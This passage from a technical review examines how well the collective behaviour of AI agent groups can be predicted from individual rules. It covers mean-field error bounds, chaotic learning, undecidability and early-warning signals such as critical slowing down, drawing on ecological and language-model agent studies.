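The average choice can be equally uninformative about a group's success. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of 24 groups of nine agents needed at least six requests to resource A and two to resource B to complete all its jobs. Giving the agents in each group different numbers, instead of one shared number, hardly changed the total number of requests to A (158 compared with 160, out of 216). But it changed how the requests were spread across the groups, and nine groups completed all their jobs. Changing whether agents had identical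 or different identifiers had a similar effect in experiments by Ezaki's group.

More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them. Even without messages, agents could share information through patient notes. Teams often failed mainly because they did not act on information they already had. Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams with direct messages rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

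In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one user had a special request. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of completed team runs, but it was in that agent's prompt at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns with Opus 5 and 62 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 percent in reruns without the rule, so the rule accounted for only part of the recovery. Letting only a team leader place the order worked no better than rerunning the cases unchanged.

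## How accurate a prediction from individual rules can be

Baumann and Starnini predicted the tipping points of their cascades to within about 1.5 percentage points. Nobody has yet used tests of single agents to predict what an open platform or a work team will do. Accuracy in the other cases lies between these extremes.

| Case | Source of the rule | What an agent perceives | Prediction and result |
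|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek flock | Program | Average heading nearby | Gradual onset of order; holds for 10,000 slow particles, fails for large, fast flocks |
| Marching locusts | Films of groups | Positions of visible neighbors | Order above a critical density; later analysis found no effect of density |
| Gathering robots | Program or magnets | Number of adjacent robots | Gathering or dispersal; correct at extreme settings, less accurate on the shape of clumps |
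| Kilobots | Program | Opinions of robots in range | Majority for the better site; correct in all 20 runs, but about three times too fast |
| Minority game | Program | Winning side in recent rounds | Critical ratio of 0.337; matches simulations |
| Crash of May 2010 | Trading records, afterward | Prices and orders | No prediction from traders' rules |
| Visible majority | Single agents' answers | Everyone's opinion | Whether and how fast a group agrees; accurate if the measurement used lists of the right length |
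| Roles on a grid | Single agents' answers | Six neighbors' roles | 0.94 probability of resolving all conflicts; both groups did |
| Naming game | The model's word probabilities | Last five encounters | Which word wins; close match in three live tests |
| Debates | Recorded debates | Messages from a few neighbors | Opinions over eight rounds; 61 to 77 percent balanced accuracy |
| Cascades | Single agents' answers | Number of contacts and of sharers | Tipping shares; within about 1.5 points |
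| Platforms and work teams | Mostly unknown | Posts, files, memories, private instructions | No prediction from single agents so far |

Knowing the rule exactly did not ensure a good prediction, since even the Vicsek rule's inventors were wrong about large flocks. Predictions for language-model agents worked best when researchers could reduce everything an agent perceived to a few numbers and measure its response to every combination of them. Final outcomes were easier to predict than the speed of a decision or how each agent's opinion changed along the way.

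Predicting how an agent will behave in a group requires observing how it responds to messages, as well as how it behaves alone. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 200 rounds. One copy sent messages to the other and ignored the replies. One category of output made up about 4 percent of what a copy produced alone or as the sender, but about 25 percent of what it produced as the receiver. Recorded messages from a third copy had nearly the same effect as live ones, so researchers could have measured this response without running a pair, provided they had the right messages in the right order. In another test, the receiver gave different answers to questions about harming people when the same five messages arrived in reverse order.

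### The guarantee for large groups

In 1970 and 1971, the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved that large random populations closely follow simple equations. Suppose a group has N similar agents, and each agent's chance of changing its choice depends only on the current share of the group making each choice. One agent's change moves those shares by about 1/N, and the random parts of many such changes mostly cancel out, so the group stays close to a rate equation like those for the Kilobots and the naming game. According to *Convergence to equilibrium for density dependent Markov jump processes* (2025), Kurtz's theorems give a good description over fixed, finite periods.

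Darling and Norris (2007), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, derived an explicit bound. The probability that the group strays from the equation by more than ε at any moment up to time t is at most

36 A t e^(2Kt) / ε².

Here A measures the size and frequency of the random jumps and is proportional to 1/N. A small difference in the group's state changes its speed by at most K times that difference. For a fixed level of confidence, the error ε is therefore proportional to e^(Kt) √(t/N), so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. The exponential factor arises because an error in the state causes an error in the speed, which adds to the error in the state.

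The bound can be far too pessimistic. For example, if agents follow a visible majority with a majority force of 2 and each answers once per round on average, their lead m changes at the rate tanh(2m) − m, which gives K = 1 and A = 2/N. The formula then requires about 1.1 million agents to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the lead stays within 0.1 of the prediction for one round, and about 700 trillion agents for ten rounds.

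The prediction would be much more accurate for real groups of this kind once they had settled. The predicted lead is 0.96, and 1,000 agents would typically stray from it by only about 0.01, because the pull of the majority shrinks every deviation. At an even split, however, the error does grow exponentially. The equation predicts that an evenly split group stays split forever, but any small lead grows by a factor of about 2.7 per round. A group of 1,000 typically reaches a lead of 0.1 after 1.2 rounds and a group of a million after 4.6, so making the group a thousand times larger delays the failure of the prediction by less than four rounds.

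*Delay-induced periodic behavior in competitive populations* (2020) gives a stronger form of the theorem, in which the probability of a large error falls exponentially with N. This form also weakens exponentially as the period gets longer.

### Errors that grow and errors that fade

A similar calculation applies to any simplified model that predicts a group step by step. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. Itkin uses a standard result that limits the total error after T steps to

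ε (L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If ε is 0.01 and L is 1.1, the limit is 0.01 after one step, 0.021 after two and 0.033 after three. It passes 0.5 after 19 steps, when a prediction of the majority's share is almost useless. Measuring the agents ten times more accurately, so that ε is 0.001, only delays this to step 42. But if ε is 0.01 and L is 0.9, earlier errors shrink with each step, and the total never exceeds 0.1 however long the group runs.

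A growth factor of 1.1 is realistic for some groups of language-model agents. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. They repeated each discussion with the same prompts and a sampling temperature of 0, then measured how far apart each committee's average preferences were between runs. The distance grew by about 2 percent per round when all agents ran the same model without assigned roles. It grew by 6 percent with roles and 10 percent with different models, but 5 percent with both.

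These runs used commercial services that are not perfectly repeatable, so the services may have added new noise throughout. Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on their own hardware with all randomness removed. Identical prompts produced identical transcripts, but rewording the question without changing its meaning often changed the final recommendation. Some of this variation appeared even when the agents judged the question alone, and discussion tended to amplify it. In the commercial runs, letting agents see 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

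Many small changes do not affect the group's decision. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), Shimao and Khern-am-nuai slightly altered a model's internal calculations while it was writing its contribution to a committee discussion. Where two tokens were nearly tied, 12 percent of the alterations changed the text that followed. Where one token was clearly ahead, none of the 2,560 alterations did. The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. Four led to a changed preference or decision, and three of the committees reached a different final decision. Because the researchers chose these 15 cases for their changed text, the numbers do not measure how often such reversals happen in ordinary use.

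Near a stable state, a mean-field prediction can stay accurate for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the group. Banerjee (2026), in *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds*, studied particles that move around a circle, influence one another and receive random pushes. Such a group may have several stable states, and it will eventually leave some of them by chance. Banerjee proved that the prediction holds until a time of roughly e^(ND) and then fails, where N is the number of particles and D measures how hard the state is to escape. If D is 0.1, this time is about 150 units for 50 particles, 22,000 for 100 and 500 million for 200.

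When the proof compares arrangements, it ignores where on the circle the particles have gathered, because that position can drift much sooner than the shape of the arrangement. The degree of order may therefore stay predictable long after the common direction becomes unpredictable. The theorem does not cover language-model agents, but the groups that got stuck on their less favored opinion or word were in similar traps. Predictions that a group will stay trapped should be more reliable for larger groups.

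### What agents perceive and remember

Kurtz's theorem assumes that the equation correctly describes the average effect of the agents' choices. A surrogate that treats every agent as average may violate this assumption, and the resulting error may not shrink as the group grows. Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* classifies groups by what their members perceive and how long they remember, then predicts how the surrogate's error depends on the number of agents.

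| What each agent perceives | Error as the group grows |
|---|---|
| One figure for the whole population | Falls as 1/√N |
| A figure for its own community | Stops falling, but is smaller with more communities |
| Its individual neighbors | Depends on the network and may grow |

A surrogate for an agent with a long memory also has to track the agent's past. Itkin measured how much past interactions influence DeepSeek by giving it a history of them and asking it to update an attitude. Together, the earlier interactions had 47 percent as much influence as the latest one, and nearly all of that came from the few just before it. A surrogate with a short memory would therefore be enough for that task.

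A mean-field prediction can be accurate even when each agent perceives very little of the group. In the naming game, agents meet partners at random, so an agent's few encounters are a fair sample of the population. The rate equation also tracks every possible memory instead of a single average.

Another kind of error comes from curved responses. Suppose agents decide whether to work after reading a price signal, and an agent that reads it correctly works with a probability of 0.90. Half of the agents read it too high and work with a probability of 0.95. The other half read it too low by the same amount and work with a probability of 0.75. The average probability is then 0.85, but a surrogate that gives every agent the correct reading predicts 0.90. Adding more agents doesn't reduce this error of 0.05. If the probability of working changed linearly with the reading, the average would be 0.90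 and the prediction would be correct.

The random differences between agents also cause an error, of about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual responses. The total error stops falling noticeably when s/√N is as small as the fixed error b, which happens at

N = (s/b)².

In the example, s is 0.1 and b is 0.05, so four agents are enough to reach the floor.

Itkin measured these curves in EconAgent, a simulated economy whose agents decide every month whether to work and how much to spend. DeepSeek's response was strongly curved for decisions about work. When simulated agents misread the economic signal independently, the surrogate's error had a floor of 0.018, and the formula predicted that the error would stop falling at about 29 agents. The error was indeed flat between 100 and 3,200 agents, but 29 is only a rough estimate, since reading the turning point from the simulated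 errors gave about 140. The response for spending was almost straight, so the formula predicted that the error would keep falling up to about 25,000 agents.

Itkin had predicted that the error for work would keep falling, and found the effect of curvature only after that prediction failed. Curvature then explained the size of the error floor without further fitting. It causes no such error when all agents receive exactly the same signal.

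Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. The main effects of shared and community signals appeared in 12 of the sets, but the size of the curvature error varied widely between models. Itkin proved the formulas for simple classes of agents, but the general claim that separate contributions from perception, memory and curvature limit the total error is a heuristic with no derivation. Itkin also stored the advance predictions together with the results, so readers cannot confirm from the records which came first.

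### Societies of surrogates

Itkin used such surrogates to imitate eight published simulations for a few dollars' worth of model queries. These imitations show why a close match with a group result can be weak evidence for an individual rule. EconAgent reported that its simulation reproduces Okun's law, a link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.918. Agents that decided whether to work by tossing a coin produced −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of agents working. EconAgent's correlation is therefore no evidence that its agents behave realistically.

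EconAgent's link between unemployment and wage inflation does depend on behavior. The published correlation was −0.619. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave −0.665 when the model reasoned first and −0.43 when it didn't. Related models that reasoned gave −0.78 and −0.84, so the close match at −0.665 may be partly luck.

Other attempts show that predictions also depend on facts that a description of the agents leaves out. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, news of a party reached 13 of them. Itkin's surrogates spread it to an average of 11.4 agents when each had about six acquaintances, but to about 7 with four acquaintances and 19 with ten. The real acquaintance network was not available, so the match at six depends on a plausible guess. In a simulated stock market, surrogates copied the traders' tendency to follow trends and one another, but large price swings appeared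 only when Itkin increased how strongly trades moved the price. That strength is a property of the market, so questioning the traders would not reveal it.

### Learning that never settles

Even a complete description may not allow long forecasts. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly choose among 50 moves. The payoffs are random but fixed. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by

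new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + expected payoff,

then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A small α gives the player a long memory, and a large β makes the player strongly favor moves with high scores. The rule for changing these probabilities contains no randomness.

When memories were short and one player's gain was the other's loss, the probabilities settled. With longer memories and less directly opposed payoffs, they often cycled or became *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences grew exponentially while the system kept moving within a limited range. A move might be extremely unlikely for a long time and then suddenly become common. Galla and Farmer could still use the ratio α/β and the correlation between the players' payoffs to calculate roughly where learning stops being stable, so they could predict the kind of behavior even when they couldn't predict its details.

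Learning is less likely to settle when a game has more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that when payoffs are unrelated and players have very many moves, learning settles only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players. This threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. Players with opposed interests tend toward chaos below their threshold, while players with shared interests usually settle on one of many stable outcomes. The shared-interest case resembles the naming game, where agents want to match and more than one word can last. Computer memory limited the simulations to small games, such as five players with four moves each, so the results for many players rest mainly on theory.

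### Undecidable rules and coarse descriptions

For some rules, no general method can determine what will eventually happen. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) studied a continuous form of Galla and Farmer's learning rule with perfect memory. They proved that a suitable game can simulate any computer program, with the program's data encoded in the players' starting probabilities. The program stops exactly when the probabilities reach a certain region. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, so none can determine for every game and starting point whether learning will come close to an equilibrium. The proof requires unlimited precision. For a related rule that proceeds in separate steps, they proved only that it can simulate computers with bounded resources.

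Much simpler rules raise the same difficulty. In an elementary *cellular automaton*, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to run every step.

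Approximate questions may still be easy to answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* groups the cells of a cellular automaton into blocks and looks for a simpler rule that the blocks obey. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule: a block stays 1 only if both neighboring blocks are also 1. Solid patches of 1s shrink steadily from their edges, so it is easy to predict how long they will last.

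Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Not all of these make prediction easier, because the coarse rule may be as complicated as the original. Some also discard everything of interest. One coarse description of rule 110 tracks only a five-cell pattern that the rule never creates, so it correctly predicts that the pattern will be absent after the first step. A coarse description is useful only if it keeps the quantity that people care about. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of air in an office. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air's temperature and pressure remain easy to predict.

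### Which limits matter for AI agents

Undecidability limits what can be proved about a group more than what can be forecast. Anyone who knows the rules can simulate the group for a fixed number of rounds, but may be unable to prove that something will never happen. This limit already applies to proving that a robot swarm has some property regardless of its size. It could also apply to agents that write and run programs, because their next action may depend on whether a program ever stops. A real computer has finite memory, so its future is decidable in principle, but checking every possible state would take far too long.

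Chaotic learning is most relevant to agents that compete repeatedly and adjust to long records of success and failure, such as trading programs. The language-model agents in most of the controlled experiments had little or no memory, and many either gained by agreeing or had no payoffs. Shimao and colleagues followed their committees for only 20 rounds and do not claim that the committees are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

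For most groups today, missing information restricts prediction sooner than either of these limits does. An agent may respond to something nobody measured, or the forecaster may assume the wrong network. Even when the description is complete, outcomes still vary by chance, as in the debates that El and colleagues repeated with identical groups.

The measured growth rates roughly indicate how far ahead a forecast could reach. If differences kept growing at the rate measured in the least stable committee, an initial error of 0.01 would reach 0.1 after about 24 rounds. At the most stable committee's rate, it would take about 104 rounds. Before then, a forecaster could measure the running group again and update the forecast's starting point.

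## Which group measurements to monitor, and what warning they give

An order parameter is useful for monitoring a group only if the available logs contain enough data to calculate it. In the naming game, a log of the agents' choices is enough to calculate the share of encounters in which both agents said the same name. On Moltbook, voters' names are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether the votes come from many agents or a few.

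The measure must also separate the states that matter. In the debates that El and colleagues studied, net opinion alone could not separate indifference from polarization, so conviction had to be measured too. Even together, these two measures can miss agents changing their views. If half of the agents firmly take each side and everybody switches sides in every round, net opinion and conviction both stay constant, but counting switches would reveal the changes. In most of the settings studied, agents that switched more than twice in eight rounds were the second most common type, after those that never switched.

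When a group is near an even split, its net opinion also often crosses zero by chance. El and colleagues therefore counted a group as having a majority only if its net opinion lay outside a band around zero. An alarm needs a similar margin.

An investigator should choose the measure and the alarm level before the event. Suppose somebody looks back at 20 unrelated measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of rising by luck before a crash. The chance that at least one rose is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. This is a reason for caution about indicators such as VPIN, whose main success was with a past crash.

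### Coordination without a chosen order parameter

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) develops several tests for coordination. One needs no order parameter, so it can be used when nobody knows in advance what form coordination will take.

Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know the others' guesses or the size of the group. If they all lower their guesses at once, the total can fall too far and then swing between too low and too high. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

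The test checks for *synergy*, which is information that two agents provide jointly but neither provides alone. Suppose two agents have each guessed high or low at random. If their guesses matched, both will guess high next, and if not, both will guess low. Seeing only one agent's guess doesn't help an observer predict the next round, but the two guesses together determine it, so the pair has one bit of synergy.

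For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated the synergy between their current guesses and their next ones, then took the median across all pairs. For comparison, Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. One broke the link between guesses and particular agents, and the other kept each agent's sequence of guesses but put it out of step with the others.

In 600 groups running GPT-4.1, synergy was higher than chance would explain under all three sets of instructions. Another test, which does use an order parameter (the error in the group's total), measured how well three agents together predicted the next error. The prediction was better than chance only when the prompt gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what others might do. But these groups did not solve the game significantly more often than the rest.

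The tests are better at comparing large sets of groups than at judging a single one. On a third test, only about 3.5 percent of the groups were significant at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce, although the combined evidence across groups was strong. The pairwise test also misses coordination that requires three or more agents. It still depends partly on the researcher's choices, since Riedl had to decide which behavior to record and reduced each guess to one of two levels.

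All these results come from one game, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such tests before describing a multi-agent system as more than the sum of its parts.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

An order parameter shows what state a group is in, and its fluctuations may show how close the group is to leaving that state. As a system approaches some tipping points, it recovers more and more slowly from small pushes, which is called *critical slowing down*. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains how this slowing can produce a warning even if nobody pushes the system deliberately.

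Let y be the distance of the order parameter from its resting value. At each step, a fraction *a* of this distance remains, and a new random push arrives:

y(t+1) = a y(t) + σ ε(t).

Here ε is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the strength of the pushes. After three steps, a deviation of 10 points shrinks to 1.25 points if *a* is 0.5, but only to about 7.3 points if *a* is 0.9. Successive values therefore resemble each other more when recovery is slow. Their correlation, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, equals *a*.

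Slow recovery also lets the effects of many pushes accumulate. The variance of y is

σ² / (1 − a²),

which is 1.33σ² when *a* is 0.5 and 5.26σ² when *a* is 0.9. The variance is about four times as large although the pushes are no stronger. As the system approaches the tipping point, *a* approaches 1 and the variance in this formula grows without limit.

The same should happen in groups of agents that follow a visible majority. Suppose the majority force β rises from 0.5 to 0.9, still below the critical value of 1, and each agent answers once per round on average. The share of a small lead that remains after a round rises from 61 to 90 percent. In a group of 1,000, the typical size of a chance lead grows from 4.5 to 10 percentage points. Neither value of β produces a lasting majority, so the average lead would not show the change.

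Scheffer and colleagues describe other possible signals. Neighboring parts of a system may become more alike, or the system may flicker between two states before settling in the new one, as large Vicsek flocks did near their transition. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) describes a signal for changes in who can reach whom. Randomly chosen members act as observers of their local connections, and the susceptibility calculated from their observations rises strongly as the network approaches the point where a large connected part appears or disappears.

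Scheffer and colleagues write that slowing down can occur before a gradual change as well as an abrupt one, so it does not show which kind is coming. They add that the timing is hard to predict because random pushes often tip a system well before it reaches the critical value.

### Tests on yeast, beehives and lakes

*Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* explains that yeast populations can collapse in a controlled way because the cells cooperate to break down the sugar they need. A population that becomes too sparse cannot sustain itself. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, researchers repeatedly diluted yeast cultures, which has the same effect as raising the death rate. The yeast remained dense at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. A model fitted to the measurements placed the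 tipping point at about 1,505. Close to this point, where a warning would matter most, noise obscured the signal more and the researchers had to watch for longer to tell whether a population was stable.

The alarm level also matters. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm set at one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than 50 percent were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10 percent and the alarm detected up to 65 percent of approaching collapses. Adding data on the organisms' traits to the population counts improved both figures at the stricter level.

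Results outside such experiments are less encouraging. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three requirements for an actionable warning: the system must have a transition preceded by slowing down, the available data must be able to reveal it, and the signal must distinguish systems that will collapse from those that will not. Their honeybee colony models met the first, but in simulations the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a year of data never produced a lasting signal.

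The team then analyzed temperature records from ten real hives. Five had severe mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both the collapsing and the surviving hives. The table gives each indicator's AUC, a score that is 1 if the indicator always ranks collapsing hives above surviving ones and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

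| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain mean did best, though with only ten hives even 0.66 could easily be luck. Hive temperature was also a poor measure of colony strength, since in some hives it stayed stable while the number of bees declined. The study is a good reason to compare any sophisticated warning signal for AI agents with a plain mean before relying on it.

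Some researchers have replaced fixed indicators with neural networks that learn to recognize approaching transitions. Bury, Sujith and colleagues trained one on many simulated systems, so it needed no past collapses of the system under study. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), they reported that it was more sensitive than the generic indicators and gave fewer false positives. It also predicted some features of the state beyond the tipping point, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do. In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022), Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues reported similar success with their network, EWSNet, on real climate shifts and population collapses.

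The first of these detectors covered only systems that change continuously. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to systems that change in steps, which would suit agents that act in rounds. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reached the conclusion in its title, although Deb had led the work on EWSNet. A detector trained on simulations will probably work only where real transitions resemble the simulated ones, and nobody has shown that they do for language-model agents.

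### Jumps without warning and warnings without jumps

Slowing down gives a warning when conditions gradually bring a system close to a tipping point. It gives no warning of a jump caused by a sudden outside change, such as a platform switching its agents to a new language model, or of a jump that happens purely by chance under constant conditions.

Warnings can also fail when a system approaches a tipping point gradually. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual warning signals do not appear. Recovery from disturbances slows only for one combination of the system's variables, so a measure that hardly reflects this combination may show no change. An operator who monitors the wrong order parameter could therefore wrongly conclude that the system is stable.

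False alarms are also common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transition. De Nobili found susceptibility peaks in grids of language-model agents, but these did not mark critical points. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in stock markets rose before every known crash studied, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed.

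Studying only systems that collapsed hides these false alarms and can make warning signs appear to have predicted collapses that happened by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point, yet 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance. Just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in the full set of runs.

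Warning signals can appear before a population collapses by chance. Such a collapse requires an unlikely series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery and widens the range of recent values. An investigator who looked only at populations that collapsed would conclude that the signals had worked, although at the time of the warning each population was still more likely to return to normal than to die out.

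The same bias could affect one of the best-known results in the field. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis in which autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes it examined, but the researchers chose those periods because the climate had changed. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many replicates, which show how often the signals appear when no abrupt change follows.

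### How many alarms are true

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 groups of agents, and 1 percent of them will tip. A detector that catches 90 percent of those 100 groups gives 90 true alarms. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 groups, it gives 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true.

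| Groups that will tip | Detected | False alarms among the rest | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 65% | 10% | 6% |

The last row uses roughly the best rates from the population experiment at its stricter alarm level. The calculation also assumes one verdict per group. If the 5 percent false-alarm rate applied to each daily check and the checks were independent, more than 99 percent of stable groups would set off at least one false alarm within 100 days.

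Whether it is good enough for 15 percent of alarms to be true depends on what the operator does after an alarm. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that beekeepers might benefit from an unreliable warning if it came a month early and let them take preventive action. Pausing a group of agents after every alarm could disrupt a lot of work, but a second test might take little effort. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 true and about 25 false alarms would remain, so 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be true.

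### Test pushes and trial runs

The second test could be a small deliberate push. In an evenly split group, an operator could briefly switch 5 percent of the agents from one side to the other, creating a lead of ten percentage points, then measure how quickly the lead shrinks. In a group of 10,000 agents that follow the majority, about 2 points would remain after three rounds at β = 0.5, and about 7 points at β = 0.9. Chance would typically change these figures by only 1 to 2 points, so a single push could distinguish the two cases.

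Passive watching takes longer because short records give imprecise estimates of autocorrelation. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from eight steps, the length of El's debates, has a standard error of about 0.3, and an estimate from 100 steps still has one of about 0.09. The records may not need to be continuous, however. *Monitoring resilience in bursts* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2024) found that short periods of intensive measurement can often show whether recovery has changed from one period to the next. Incomplete logs also distort these indicators, according to *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*.

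Researchers who push a system also know when the push happened and how large it was. Someone who only watches the system may mistake stronger outside disturbances for slower recovery. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, researchers disturbed each algal population eight times and found that recovery rate, autocorrelation and variability all changed with temperature. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem* considers pushing only one part of a system, which limits the possible damage.

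Scheffer and colleagues note that the pushes can be very small. This matters because the range of disturbances from which a system recovers shrinks as it nears a tipping point, so a push that was safe last month could tip the group today. Unlike ecologists, operators who can save their AI agents' prompts and memories can push a copy of the group and leave the original alone. Many copies would also provide the replicates that Boettiger and Hastings recommend.

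Before deployment, an operator can look for the tipping point by varying a control parameter such as group size. Riedl did this in 7,150 trial runs of the guessing game, with 50 groups for each combination of 13 group sizes and 11 sampling temperatures. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent, so the odds for 15 agents were roughly 37 percent of those for three. The fitted curve declined gradually, but it could not have shown a threshold even if there was one.

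A sweep is more informative than a warning signal because it shows what happens on the other side of a transition. Its main weakness is that it covers only the conditions tested. Extrapolating to larger groups can be misleading, as it was with the Vicsek model, and results from one language model may not apply to the next. It is therefore best to include group sizes larger than those planned, and to repeat the sweep when the model or prompt changes.

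### Warning signals in language-model groups

One study, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for critical slowing down in populations of language-model agents. It simulated small communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in shared factories and needed resources to survive. Agents could give each other resources or attack each other, and those that ran out of resources were removed. The order parameter was the number of surviving agents, and one control parameter was the share of agents whose prompt told them to hold or reject a certain value, such as benevolence.

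Zhang and colleagues first varied this share in steps of 25 percentage points and reported abrupt changes resembling phase transitions. For example, the average population over the run was nearly twice as large when every agent valued benevolence as when 75 percent did. But each setting had only three runs, each starting with 15 agents, so the changes could be due to chance, and the sweep gives only a rough idea of where a threshold might be.

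They then estimated how far each kind of community was from collapse. From the recorded population changes, they calculated a stable size and a lower threshold below which communities tended to shrink. The gap between the two is how many agents a community could lose and still survive. Separately, they measured the autocorrelation of the population in runs that did not collapse.

| Value that half of the agents rejected | Gap, in agents | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
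|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

Autocorrelation rises as the gap shrinks, as the theory predicts. The agreement is encouraging, but there are only four conditions, both measurements come from the same set of simulations, and some of the differences in autocorrelation are tiny. An operator who measured 0.989 in a single community could not tell whether it was in danger without knowing the normal value for communities of that kind.

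Zhang and colleagues compared different communities after the runs had ended, so they did not test whether autocorrelation rises within a single community early enough to warn of its collapse. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these signals can forecast a sudden change in a running group of language-model agents.

Such a test would be much easier to run on AI agents than on bees or lakes. Researchers could run hundreds of identical groups, keep conditions constant in half of them, and slowly move the other half toward a known tipping point, for instance by adding committed agents to a naming game. They could set the alarm level in advance, count the missed and false alarms, and compare these counts with those from watching only the size of the majority.
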